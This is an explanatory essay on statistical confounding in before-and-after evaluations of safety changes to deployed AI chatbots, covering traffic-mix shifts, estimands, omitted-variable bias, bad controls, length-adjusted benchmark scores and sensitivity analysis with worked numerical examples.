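# Confounding in before-and-after evaluations of deployed AI models

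## What a before-and-after comparison of a deployed model measures

A before-and-after evaluation compares an AI model's behavior before and after a change. The evaluations discussed here cover deployed models, meaning those the public already uses. People type requests, or prompts, into a product such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, and a model writes responses. The developer sometimes makes a change, called an intervention, to make the responses safer. It may retrain the model, add a filter that blocks certain outputs, route sensitive conversations to a different model, or rewrite the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the model receives with every prompt.

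To find out whether an intervention worked, the developer samples production traffic (users' real conversations with the model) from before and after the intervention. A grader, either a person or another model, labels each response as desired or undesired under a written standard. The undesired-response rate is the share of responses labeled undesired, and the developer reports how far it fell. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that responses falling short of the company's standard in mental-health conversations became 65% to 80% less frequent after an update to ChatGPT's default model.

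Health researchers call this design an uncontrolled before-and-after study. *How to study improvement interventions* explains that the design assumes any difference between the two measurements comes from the intervention, so it does not account for changes that were happening anyway. Such changes are common with chatbots. A product's users in November differ somewhat from its users in August, they ask about different things, and the developer has probably altered something else. The measured difference combines the effect of the intervention with the effects of these other changes, a problem statisticians call confounding.

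### Potential outcomes and the conditions for a fair comparison

An effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. For a single conversation, let Y be 1 if the grader labels the response undesired and 0 if not. Y(1) is the outcome with the intervention and Y(0) is the outcome without it. Statisticians call the pair potential outcomes. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) applies the same notation to many of the decisions in building a language model, from the mixture of training data to the wording of a prompt template.

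A log records only one of a conversation's two potential outcomes. A conversation from July ran on the old system, so its outcome under the new system is unknown. An estimate of the average effect therefore has to compare different conversations, and confounders can bias that comparison. A confounder is a variable that differs between the compared groups for reasons other than the intervention and also affects the outcome. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a router, a program that decides which of several models will answer a query. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model may do worse in the logs because its queries were harder.

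The standard repair is to compare like with like. An analyst sorts conversations into kinds by their covariates (recorded variables such as topic, language or type of account), takes the difference within each kind, and averages the differences. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, give the formula, in which A is 1 for conversations with the intervention and 0 for those without, s is a kind of conversation, and Pr(s) is that kind's share of the traffic:

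E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = Σₛ { E[Y | A = 1, s] − E[Y | A = 0, s] } × Pr(s)

The left side is the average effect, which nobody can observe, while the right side contains only rates and shares that an analyst can compute from logs. The two sides are equal only under certain conditions, and most disputes over before-and-after results are about whether those conditions hold.

One condition is selection on observables, which means that no other confounder remains once the recorded covariates are held fixed. It has many names, and VanderWeele and Shpitser list "ignorability", "exchangeability" and "no unmeasured confounding" among them. They also point out that researchers generally cannot test for confounding without experimental data or strong further assumptions. Having a large and detailed log is therefore not enough to show that the condition holds.

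The formula also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of conversation in the analysis could have occurred both with and without the intervention. If a developer releases a voice mode on the same day as a new filter, voice conversations exist only with the filter, so there is no earlier rate to subtract. Finally, the notation is valid only if one person's outcome does not depend on whether other people received the intervention. Chatbot users may well violate this condition because they share prompts, and a phrasing that gets around a new filter can spread from one user to thousands.

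Mediators do not belong among the covariates, even though they correlate with the outcome. A mediator is a variable that the intervention changes and through which it affects the outcome, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect. The most obvious mediator is the text of the response. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) bases its analysis on a diagram in which the choice of model affects the outcome only through the output. Suppose an update teaches the model to mention crisis hotlines. An analyst who compares only responses that mention a hotline, before and after the update, would miss the benefit of that change. Adjusting for later messages in a conversation causes the same problem, because the user writes them in reaction to the model's earlier answers. The opening prompt is safer to adjust for, though it can also depend on what the user learned from the model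 in previous conversations.

### The same improvement under three traffic mixes

Suppose a chatbot receives two kinds of prompt, ordinary and hard. Before the intervention, 1% of responses to ordinary prompts and 10% of responses to hard ones are undesired. Afterwards the rates are 0.8% and 8%, a true fall of 20% in each. Hard prompts make up 10% of traffic before the intervention, so the overall rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%.

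The overall rate the developer sees next depends on the traffic mix, which is the share of traffic from each kind of prompt, user and setting. If hard prompts grow to 20% of traffic, the new overall rate is 0.8 × 0.8% + 0.2 × 8% = 2.24%. If they shrink to 5%, it is 0.95 × 0.8% + 0.05 × 8% = 1.16%.

| Share of hard prompts afterwards | Overall rate before | Overall rate after | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
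| 20% | 1.9% | 2.24% | rise of 18% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 1.16% | fall of 39% |
| 10% (old mix held fixed) | 1.9% | 1.52% | fall of 20% |

In the first row, the model has improved on every kind of prompt, yet the overall rate has gone up, which is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Even a rise in hard prompts from 10% to a little over 15%, well short of doubling, is enough to cancel the whole improvement. The overall rate can also fall when the model hasn't improved. If the old rates of 1% and 10% stay the same, a drop in hard prompts from 10% to 5% lowers the overall rate from 1.9% to 1.45%, and the developer could announce a 24% reduction that its intervention did not cause.

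The last row of the table gives the right answer because it applies the new rates to the old mix: 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.52%. This is the formula from the previous subsection, applied to two kinds of conversation. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic, which they call standardisation, to compare death rates between a young population and an old one.

The choice of mix did not affect the percentage reduction here because both rates fell by the same proportion, but usually they will not. If an intervention halves the rate on hard prompts from 10% to 5% and leaves the rate on ordinary prompts at 1%, the overall reduction is 26% on traffic with 10% hard prompts, 36% with 20%, and 17% with 5%. All three figures are correct, so a percentage reduction has no definite meaning unless the evaluator specifies the mix. For this reason, Jin and Syrgkanis define a model's average value only relative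 to a stated target distribution of contexts.

In real logs, as in the example, more data does not remove the bias. A million graded responses would make the figure of 2.24% very precise but no less misleading, because the size of confounding does not depend on the size of the sample, as Schmidt (2017) notes in *Randomised and non-randomised studies*. Standardisation also corrects only for the kinds of prompt that the analyst has distinguished. If "hard" covers both homework about poisons and determined attempts to extract a recipe, and the second group grows within the category, the hard prompts of the later period are harder than the earlier ones and some bias remains. The omitted-variable formula gives the exact size of that bias.

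### Two things a developer might want to know

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. A safety intervention has at least two possible estimands, and reports of before-and-after results often don't specify which one was used. The first is the change in the model's behaviour on a fixed mix of traffic. The second is the total change the intervention caused in the rate of that behaviour in deployment, including any part that comes from changes in who uses the product and what they ask.

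In the earlier case, hard prompts fell from 10% to 5% of traffic. The university term may have ended, sending home the students who liked to provoke the chatbot, or the new model may have refused them so consistently that they gave up. The logs could be identical in both cases. The fixed-mix estimand is 20% under either explanation, because the analyst treats the shift in prompts as a confounder and removes it.

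The total effect compares the rate after the launch with the rate the same weeks would have had without the intervention. If the students left for the summer, 5% of prompts in those weeks would have been hard anyway and the rate would have been 1.45%, so the intervention cut the rate from 1.45% to 1.16%, which is again 20%. If the new model drove the students away, then without it the share of hard prompts would have stayed at 10% and the rate at 1.9%. The shift in prompts is then a mediator, and the intervention caused the full 39% reduction. A mixture of the two causes is more likely than either alone. If the share of hard prompts would have fallen to 8% without the intervention, the untreated rate would have been 1.72% and the total effect about 33%. The two headline rates are not enough to determine which answer is right, because that depends on why the traffic changed.

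Users do adapt to a new model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2023 experiment in which 1,893 participants (the final sample) tried to reproduce a target picture with an image generator. They were randomly assigned OpenAI's older DALL-E 2 or its newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which. The DALL-E 3 group's images were 0.0164 closer to the target on a similarity scale. Running the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3 gave a gain of 0.0084, about 51% of the total. Another 48% came from differences in the prompts. People with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and reused and refined their earlier attempts more.

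The effect on a fixed mix is 0.0084, and the total effect is 0.0164. We can call 0.0164 the total effect because users were randomly assigned, so the two groups' prompts could differ only by chance or because of the model. The study also shows how much the choice of fixed mix can matter. On DALL-E 2, the DALL-E 3 group's prompts did only 0.0020 better than the DALL-E 2 group's own prompts, a difference well within chance. Subtracting this from the total effect gives a model effect of about 0.0144 on the newer prompts, far more than the 0.0084 on the older ones. The experiment measured image similarity rather than safety, and it covered a single upgrade and sessions of under half an hour. But the mechanism is fairly general, since people often change what they ask after seeing what a model returns.

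Without randomisation, the cause of a shift is much harder to identify. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which follows individual ChatGPT users over time, reports that their conversations covered increasingly diverse topics, with a marked rise after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and that use for health and mental health grew. The new model may have encouraged these changes, but diversity was already climbing steadily, so some of the later rise would presumably have happened without it.

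The best estimand depends on the decision. A team choosing between two versions of a model wants the fixed-mix effect. A regulator asking whether the public now sees fewer dangerous responses on a platform wants the total effect. That effect covers only one platform, though, and a user driven away by a stricter model may take the same request to a competitor.

### How prompts, users and settings shift

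Traffic changes in three ways that matter for a comparison, and published usage data contain examples of each.

The same people may ask different things over time. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified about a million messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans. The work-related share of messages fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, while daily volume grew from 451 million messages to 2,627 million. The paper attributes the decline mainly to changing habits within each cohort of users and much less to new users. If work messages have a lower undesired-response rate than personal ones, which seems plausible for an outcome such as emotional dependence, a shift of this size would raise the overall rate even if the model did not change.

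Or the mix of users may change while each user's habits stay much the same. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) studied Bing Copilot, a Microsoft chatbot, from April to September 2024. Simple information lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten. But when the researchers followed about 12,000 individual users, they found that each changed rather little; newcomers who differed from earlier adopters drove the trend. The sample left out everyone who had used Copilot in the first three months of the year, so the percentages describe recent arrivals, not all of Copilot's traffic. Even so, an analyst who adjusted for the mix of users but not for what they ask would account for most of the shift on Copilot and miss most of it on ChatGPT.

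Settings are everything else about the system that can alter a response, including the system prompt, the available tools, the default model and hidden processing of the user's words. Chatterji and colleagues mention that OpenAI occasionally updates both the weights (the numerical parameters) of ChatGPT's models and the system prompt. DALL-E 3, by default, has a language model rewrite each prompt before generating an image, without showing the user. Jahani and colleagues gave a third group of participants DALL-E 3 with this rewriting left on, and its advantage over DALL-E 2 was 58% smaller than with the rewriting off. An evaluator who compared the two generators without knowing about the default would have attributed the combined effect of the new model and the rewriting to the model alone.

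All this assumes that the grader stays the same. If the developer revises its standard between the two periods, or replaces the model that applies it, the rate can change even if the responses don't. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones for this reason. A grader that stays the same can also mislead if it is biased. Frauen and colleagues describe an automated judge that favors long responses. With such a judge, an update that makes answers longer would look like an improvement, and grading more answers would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

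### Why a launch to everyone at once is harder

In an ordinary observational study, some people get the treatment and others do not over the same period. The two groups may differ in many ways, but an analyst can look for untreated people who resemble the treated ones. Logs from a service where users pick their own model have this structure, because on any given day some conversations use one model and some use another, and that day's news affects both.

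A global launch removes this possibility because all users move to the new system on the same day. The intervention is present in every conversation after the launch and in none before it, so there is no overlap and the date cannot serve as a covariate. An analyst can still adjust for things that change with the date, such as topic or country, if the log records them. The effects of any other changes that week remain in the estimate.

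Shortening the window helps only partly, because usage can change within a few months. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) tracks Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat over 114 days in the summer of 2025 and reports a clear shift from looking up information to refining documents. Following the same users across a launch removes the effect of changes in who uses the product, but not of changes that affect all users at once. A second work titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), on India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, shows how large these shared changes can be. Between users' first three active months and their last three, the share of conversations in which they expressed views or feelings without asking for anything rose by 9.6 to 16.2 percentage points, depending on the country. The quarterly curves for people who joined in 2022–23 and those who joined in 2024 had a correlation of 0.98, and a panel of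 long-term users would still have shown the full drift.

Public health researchers have faced the same problem for decades, with laws and campaigns that reach a whole country at once. Schmidt gives the mass-media campaign, where no unexposed group exists, as the proper setting for a before-and-after study without a control, and holds that the design can detect only large effects. The worked example supports this. With undesired rates of 1% and 10% in the two categories, a change of mix alone can lower the overall rate from 1.9% to no less than 1%, a fall of 47%. A fall of 90% would therefore have to reflect a real change in behaviour, at least if the rate is uniform within each category, whereas a fall of 20% could come from a change of mix, a change in behaviour, or both.

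Repeated measurement makes a before-and-after comparison somewhat more reliable. In an interrupted time series, the analyst measures the outcome many times before the intervention, projects the trend forward, and estimates the effect as the difference between the projected and observed outcomes. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) illustrates the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places in January 2005. In 59 months of hospital data, admissions for acute coronary events fell by 11% at the ban. The method handles slow drift well, but it can't separate the intervention's effect from that of another event on the same date. The tutorial lists possible alternative explanations even for the Italian result, such as a new blood test that was changing how hospitals diagnosed these events.

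Developers can themselves create rival explanations for a change in a model's results by making other changes alongside a model update. Around the time of its update, OpenAI also widened access to crisis hotlines, re-routed sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. It attributed the fall in the rate of undesired responses in self-harm conversations to the additional safeguards and the improved model together. Its data could not support a more specific claim, because the model's share of the fall can't be calculated from a single drop that followed several changes.

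The remedies that Lopez Bernal and colleagues list all separate the intervention from the date. A developer can introduce the change in different places at different times, withdraw it for a while to see whether the rate rises again, or keep a control group that doesn't receive it. *Are We in Control?* argues for the control group in particular, because its series provides a real-world counterfactual, while the basic design has only a projected trend. A chatbot developer could simply leave a random 5% of accounts on the old system for two weeks after the launch. News, holidays and new features would then reach both groups on the same days.

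## Omitted-variable bias and the choice of covariates

Without a control group, an analyst can only adjust for the covariates in the log and then ask how much the missing ones could distort the result. For a linear regression, a formula gives the exact distortion.

### The omitted-variable formula

As before, let A be 1 for conversations after the intervention and 0 for earlier ones, and let Y be the graded outcome. Let U be a variable that the analyst leaves out. Suppose that the outcome follows the equation

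Y = α + τA + γU + ε

Here τ is the effect of the intervention with U held fixed, and γ is the amount by which the outcome rises when U rises by one unit. The last term, ε, collects everything else, and the derivation assumes that its average is the same in both periods. Averaging each side within each period gives

E[Y | A = 1] = α + τ + γ × E[U | A = 1]

E[Y | A = 0] = α + γ × E[U | A = 0]

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

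E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = τ + γ × { E[U | A = 1] − E[U | A = 0] }

The left side, the before-and-after difference, differs from the true effect τ by the effect of the omitted variable U on the outcome times the difference in U between the two periods. If the regression already includes other covariates, the formula still holds, but the relevant difference in U is the one that remains with those covariates held fixed. Statisticians call this Cochran's formula and econometricians call it the omitted-variable bias formula, as *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) notes.

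In the traffic-mix example, U is 1 for a hard prompt and 0 for an ordinary one. The share of hard prompts grew by 0.10. After the intervention, the undesired-response rate was 8% for hard prompts and 0.8% for ordinary ones, a difference of 7.2 percentage points. The bias is 0.10 × 7.2 = 0.72 points. The true effect on the old mix was a fall of 0.38 points, and adding the bias gives −0.38 + 0.72 = +0.34 points, the rise that the developer measured.

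But the gap between prompt types was 9 points before the intervention, so the example has no single γ. The gap of 7.2 applies when estimating the effect on the old mix. For the effect on the new mix, −0.56 points, the gap of 9 applies, and −0.56 + 0.90 is again +0.34. An ordinary regression with one coefficient for the period and one for prompt type gives neither effect. With equal numbers of conversations from each period, its estimate is about −0.445 points, because it gives most weight to the prompt types that are common in both periods, and those weights match no actual traffic. An analyst who wants the effect on a particular mix should let the effect differ by prompt type and then average over that mix.

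The same arithmetic applies within a category. Suppose determined attempts to extract a dangerous recipe grow from 30% to 50% of hard prompts, replacing innocent homework questions. Suppose also that, after the intervention, these attempts have an undesired-response rate 10 points higher than the homework questions do. The shift then raises the rate for hard prompts by 0.20 × 10 = 2 points. Since hard prompts are 10% of the old mix, the standardised estimate is off by 0.2 points, enough to hide about half of a true fall of 0.38 points.

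An analyst often knows the sign of each factor but not its size. The comparison understates the improvement if risky prompts became more common and overstates it if they became rarer. Knowing only the direction of the bias can still be useful to a reader of a developer's announcement.

### Covariates that help

An omitted variable biases the estimate only if it shifted between the periods and also affects the outcome, so these are the variables an analyst needs. Topic, language, country and type of account are the usual candidates, because logs often contain them and the model has little influence over them.

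A variable that affects the outcome but has the same distribution in both periods causes no bias. Including it can still make the estimate more precise, because it explains some of the scatter in the outcome. The gain is usually small when the outcome is a rare failure. In the traffic-mix example, prompt type explains about 4% of the variation in the outcome within each period, so a balanced variable that predicted the outcome equally well would shrink the standard error by about 2%. Such variables are worth including mainly because nobody can be sure beforehand that they are balanced.

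*The sensitivity of linear regression coefficients' confidence limits* (2009) finds that a variable's link with the treatment, which researchers measure less often, matters more to omitted-variable bias than its link with the outcome. Evaluators should therefore tabulate how every recorded covariate changed from before the launch to after it, as well as which covariates predict bad responses.

### Covariates that make the estimate worse

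Adjusting for some of the variables in the log introduces bias that the raw comparison did not have. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, by Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, sorts covariates by their place in a causal diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects.

Colliders, like mediators, are covariates to leave out. A collider is a variable that two others both affect. If those two are the intervention and the outcome, or causes of them, comparing conversations with the same value of the collider creates a correlation that was not there before.

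User complaints are a good example of a collider. Suppose that an update has no effect on the rate of undesired responses, which is 5% both before and after. Users complain about 20% of undesired responses in both periods. They also complain about 1% of acceptable responses before the update, but 3% after it, because the new model's stiff manner annoys them. Among conversations with a complaint, the undesired share is 0.05 × 0.20 / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 51%, before the update and about 26% after it. A developer that graded only these conversations would wrongly conclude that the update had halved the rate of undesired responses, when the share fell only because users complained about more of the acceptable ones.

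Later user turns are mediators of the update's effect, and they also depend on the state the user was in from the start. For example, some users send an upset second message because the first answer was bad, and others because they were already distressed. If the update prevents many bad first answers, most of the remaining upset messages come from users who were already distressed, and their conversations are harder to handle well. An analyst who compares "upset" conversations before and after the update is then comparing different mixes of users.

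A flag for "sensitive conversations" can also bias the comparison, because developers tend to revise the flag when they revise the safeguard. Suppose the old flag caught 1,000 severe conversations a day, with an undesired-response rate of 10%. The new safeguard comes with a broader flag that catches the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 milder ones with a rate of 2%. The rate among flagged conversations drops from 10% to 6%, even though no response has changed. If the developer has kept the old prompts, it can fix this fairly easily by applying one version of the flag to the prompts from both periods. The flag should be based only on the user's opening prompt, since a flag that also used the model's answer would again depend on the intervention.

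All of these variables take their values after the intervention, so a ban on later variables would exclude them. But the ban does not catch every bad control. *Behavioral Causal Inference* (2023) works through an example from Cinelli, Forney and Pearl with this diagram:

A ← X₁ → X₂ ← X₃ → Y

The intervention has no effect on the outcome here, and the raw comparison correctly gives zero, but adjusting for X₂ can make the estimate differ from zero. Suppose a chatbot has an optional new model. Enthusiasts (X₁) choose it early and also join an online forum about the product (X₂). People in distress (X₃) join the forum too, looking for company, and their conversations go wrong more often. Forum members who aren't enthusiasts are more likely to have joined because of distress, so members on the old model tend to be more distressed than members on the new one. Adjusting for membership therefore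 makes the new model look safer than it is. This bias arises only when users choose the intervention themselves, so it is a greater risk in opt-in releases than in a launch to everyone at once.

The last kind of bad control predicts only the intervention. Suppose a new filter reaches people when they update a phone app. Some makes of phone install the update automatically, while owners of other makes choose when to install it. Cautious owners update sooner and also write less risky prompts, but the log has no measure of caution. Adjusting for the make of phone, which is unrelated to what people ask, discards the accidental differences in who has the filter. The comparison then relies more on owners' choices, which depend on caution.

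The formula gives the size of this effect. The difference in U between the groups equals Cov(A, U) / Var(A) when the regression includes no other variables. Adjusting for a variable unrelated to U does not change the numerator, but it shrinks the denominator by the share of the variation in A that the variable explains. If the make of phone explains half of that variation, the remaining bias doubles. The variable creates no bias itself, so if no confounder remains, adjusting for it only makes the estimate less precise.

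These distinctions depend on causes, which a correlation in the log cannot establish. A program that selects covariates by predictive power alone would probably keep user complaints, because they predict bad responses well. Someone who knows the product has to remove them before the program runs.

### Response length and the GPT-6 Luna update

Deciding whether to control for response length is harder. An update often changes length, which makes it a mediator, but graders may also favor long answers just for being long, and an evaluator has good reason to remove that effect from the score.

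OpenAI deals with this problem on HealthBench, its benchmark of health conversations, in which a grader checks each answer against a list of criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models it released that August, describes the adjustment. The company ran several models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line of score against length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. On the main HealthBench set, which has a 100-point scale, a longer answer loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters above that length, and a shorter one gains points at the same rate:

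adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (length − 2,000) / 500

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the default model for free ChatGPT users, to give briefer and less flattering replies. According to the news site Infobae, which reported on OpenAI's addendum to the model's system card, mean response length fell from 3,361 to 2,970 characters and the length-adjusted HealthBench score fell from 50.4 to 48.2. The score therefore adjusts for length, which the update itself changed. Infobae gives no raw scores, but they can be calculated if those lengths refer to the main HealthBench set and OpenAI still used its August penalty, which seems likely but is an assumption.

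| Model | Mean length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 1,514 | 52.1 | 55.0 |
| *Change* | *−408* | *+1.2* | *+3.6* |
| GPT-6 Luna, 7 October | 3,361 | about 58.5 (calculated) | 50.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 29 October | 2,970 | about 54.0 (calculated) | 48.2 |
| *Change* | *−391* | *about −4.5* | *−2.2* |

On this calculation, adjusting for length hides about half of Luna's decline. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI published both scores, and the adjustment accounts for two thirds of the gain over GPT-5.5 Instant. The benchmark's questions are fixed, so traffic doesn't affect either comparison, and the whole difference between the columns comes from the decision to adjust for length.

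Whether to use the raw or the adjusted column depends on why longer answers score higher. According to OpenAI's card, a longer answer may contain more valuable information, and it also has more chances to satisfy criteria even when the extra text is of little use. An evaluator would want to remove only the second effect. The verbosity experiment can't separate the two, because a model that has to be brief will cut both padding and content. If Luna's shorter answers left out a warning to go to hospital, the raw score would reflect the full loss, while the adjusted score would offset part of it because the answers were shorter. For a safety question, such as whether users still receive the warnings they need, the raw score seems the better starting point. The adjusted score is more useful for detecting whether a developer has raised its results by padding.

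Luna's adjusted score fell even with that reward. Infobae also reports that the new version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures. The decline is therefore unlikely to be due only to the grader's bias toward long answers.

OpenAI estimated the length penalty by changing the verbosity of the same models, which has a clear advantage over adjusting for length in production logs. In logs, long answers often go with difficult questions, so the slope of outcome on length would partly measure difficulty.

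The adjustment can be large enough to reverse a ranking. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, uses the August penalties for two of the HealthBench variants. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B has an adjusted score of 25.25, compared with 41.21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, and Sol's about 1,700. Without the penalty, KMed-31B leads by roughly 42 to 39.

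The relationship between length and score may also not be linear. *MDIA* (2026), on a system that combines several AI agents to answer clinicians' questions, reports an average score of 0.47 for answers under 2,000 characters, 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000, and 0.71 for those between 4,000 and 5,000. The developers attribute the low score of the shortest answers to missing essentials. They didn't vary length at random, so the figures also reflect which questions got short answers. Still, scores plausibly fall steeply below some minimum length, and OpenAI's linear adjustment adds points there at the usual rate. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a similar slope, 0.058 on a scale of 0 to 1 for each 1,000 characters, but limits this problem by giving zero to any answer with a safety-critical error, whatever its length.

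### How strong a missing confounder would have to be

Confounders missing from the log can still bias the estimate after an analyst has chosen the covariates. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to overturn the result. One version, Rosenbaum bounds, applies to matched comparisons. Cinelli and Hazlett's *Making Sense of Sensitivity* (2020) rewrites the omitted-variable bias formula so that the analyst doesn't need to guess the units of an unmeasured variable.

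The new units are partial R² values. A partial R² is the share of the variation left in one variable, after accounting for certain others, that a further variable explains. Let R²_A be the share of the remaining variation in the intervention that U explains once the covariates are held fixed. Let R²_Y be the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that U explains once both the covariates and the intervention are held fixed. The size of the bias is then

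|bias| = √( R²_Y × R²_A / (1 − R²_A) ) × sd(Y) / sd(A)

where sd(Y) is the standard deviation of the outcome after removing what the intervention and covariates predict, and sd(A) is the standard deviation of the intervention after removing what the covariates predict. The prompt-type example makes a good check. With equal numbers of conversations in each period, prompt type explains 2.0% of the variation in period and 3.8% of the remaining variation in outcome. The formula gives a bias of 0.785 points, and adding this to the regression's estimate of −0.445 gives the measured +0.34.

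The analyst can replace the standard deviations with figures that any regression program prints. These are t, the estimate divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. The bias is as large as the whole estimate when

R²_Y × R²_A / (1 − R²_A) = f², where f = |t| / √(degrees of freedom)

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value, RV, is the solution in which the confounder explains the same share of both variables. Setting both shares equal to RV gives RV² / (1 − RV) = f², a quadratic equation with the solution

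RV = ½ × ( √(f⁴ + 4f²) − f² )

A confounder with both shares below RV can't erase the estimate. If one share is below RV, the confounder can erase the estimate only if the other is above it, as *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains.

Chance alone would almost never produce a result with t = 10 and a million degrees of freedom. But for this result, f = 10 / 1,000 = 0.01, and RV = ½ × (√0.00040001 − 0.0001) = 0.00995, or about 1%. A confounder that explained 1% of the remaining variation in both the outcome and the intervention would reduce the estimate to zero, and one that explained 0.8% of each would make it statistically insignificant at the 5% level. A confounder that explained all the remaining variation in the outcome would need to explain only 0.01% of that in the intervention to reduce the estimate to zero.

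The same t from a smaller sample is much more robust:

| t | Degrees of freedom | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 39% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1.0% |

To reach a t of 10, an effect must be large relative to the ordinary scatter of the outcome in a sample of 400, but can be tiny in a sample of a million. Collecting more conversations raises t but barely changes f or the robustness value, which depends on f. A developer with a huge log can therefore report a very precise result that a modest shift in traffic would explain away.

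A result with a robustness value of 1% can still be informative, because rare yes-or-no outcomes are hard to predict and even a powerful cause explains little of their variation. In the example, hard prompts are ten times as likely as ordinary ones to get an undesired response, yet prompt type explains only 3.8% of the variation in the outcome. The developer's measured rise of 0.34 points has a robustness value of 1.2%. Prompt type explains more than that share of the variation in both the treatment and the outcome, so omitting it could turn a fall into a rise. The analyst has to judge whether a confounder that strong is likely for this outcome, and 1% is not a small share when the best predictor in the log explains only about 4%.

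The percentages also depend on the unit of analysis. A launch changes the system for whole days at a time, and the 2026 work on clustered treatment applies the formula to group averages. If an analyst averages the same data by day, and the daily rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 points around the average for their period, the measured rise of 0.34 points has a robustness value of 56% instead of 1.2%. The evidence is no stronger, however, because a confounder can also explain more of the variation between days. If hard prompts were a steady 10% of traffic on every day before the launch and a steady 20% afterwards, their share would explain practically all of the day-to-day variation in the intervention. An analyst should therefore compare a robustness value only with confounders measured at the same level.

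The calculation fails if something else changes on launch day. If the developer adds a crisis hotline on the same date as a new model, the hotline is present exactly when the new model is, so R²_A is 100% and the denominator 1 − R²_A is zero. Even the highest robustness value therefore does not protect a result against this kind of confounder.

### Sensitivity analysis for machine-learning estimators

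A linear regression on a few labels can miss most of what makes one prompt riskier than another, so analysts increasingly use flexible machine-learning models to predict the outcome from the conversation's recorded features. The omitted-variable bias formula for linear regression doesn't cover such models, but *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to them.

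Their central result has the same two ingredients as the linear version. Let θ be the effect an analyst would estimate with the omitted variables and θₛ the effect without them. As *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) restates the result, the difference between θ and θₛ is the covariance of two errors:

θ − θₛ = E[ (gₛ − g) × (αₛ − α) ]

The function g is the best prediction of the outcome from the intervention and all relevant covariates, including the omitted ones, and gₛ is the best prediction without the omitted ones. The function α gives the weights used to calculate the effect from the outcomes. For an average effect, a conversation with the intervention has a weight of 1/p, where p is the probability that a conversation of its kind occurred with the intervention, and a conversation without it has a weight of −1/(1 − p). The αₛ weights use probabilities calculated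 without the omitted variables. The bias is zero if omitting these variables changes only the prediction or only the weights, because one of the two errors is then zero.

Nobody can calculate g or α without the missing data. But the covariance of two errors can't exceed the product of their typical sizes, and partial R² values limit those sizes without assuming a linear model. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that an analyst can therefore bound the bias by judging only the most that the omitted variables could explain. Their theory also covers the effect of a shift in covariates, such as the part of a rise in the overall rate that came from a change in the traffic mix.

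With the extension, the analyst no longer has to assume linear relationships, but missing overlap is still a problem. When p is close to 0 or 1 for some kind of conversation, the weights become very large, and a small error in p can change the estimate a lot.

### Choosing a plausible strength

A bound on the bias is only as reliable as the judgment used to set it. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), an overview of open problems in causal inference, notes that sensitivity analysis usually requires direct judgments about how large the biases could plausibly be. These judgments are hard to make, because few people have an intuition about whether an unmeasured variable explains 1% or 3% of the variation in another variable.

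Most analysts respond by benchmarking the hypothetical confounder against a covariate they have measured. In the traffic-mix example, the estimate after adjustment for prompt type is −0.445 points, with a robustness value of about 1.6%. Prompt type explained 2.0% of the variation in the intervention and 3.8% of the variation in the outcome. An unrecorded confounder about as strong as prompt type, acting in the opposite direction, could therefore erase the result. If the analyst is confident that no confounder as strong as prompt type is missing, the estimate looks fairly safe.

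Observed covariates may give no basis for confidence that a missing confounder is too weak to change a result. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) repeats a warning from the literature that there is no inherent reason why the bias from observed variables should reveal the bias from unobserved ones. The warning is a serious one for chatbots because their logs usually lack the user's intent, which may matter more than the country and account type that software records automatically. An analyst who compares the missing confounder with weak covariates will judge almost any result robust.

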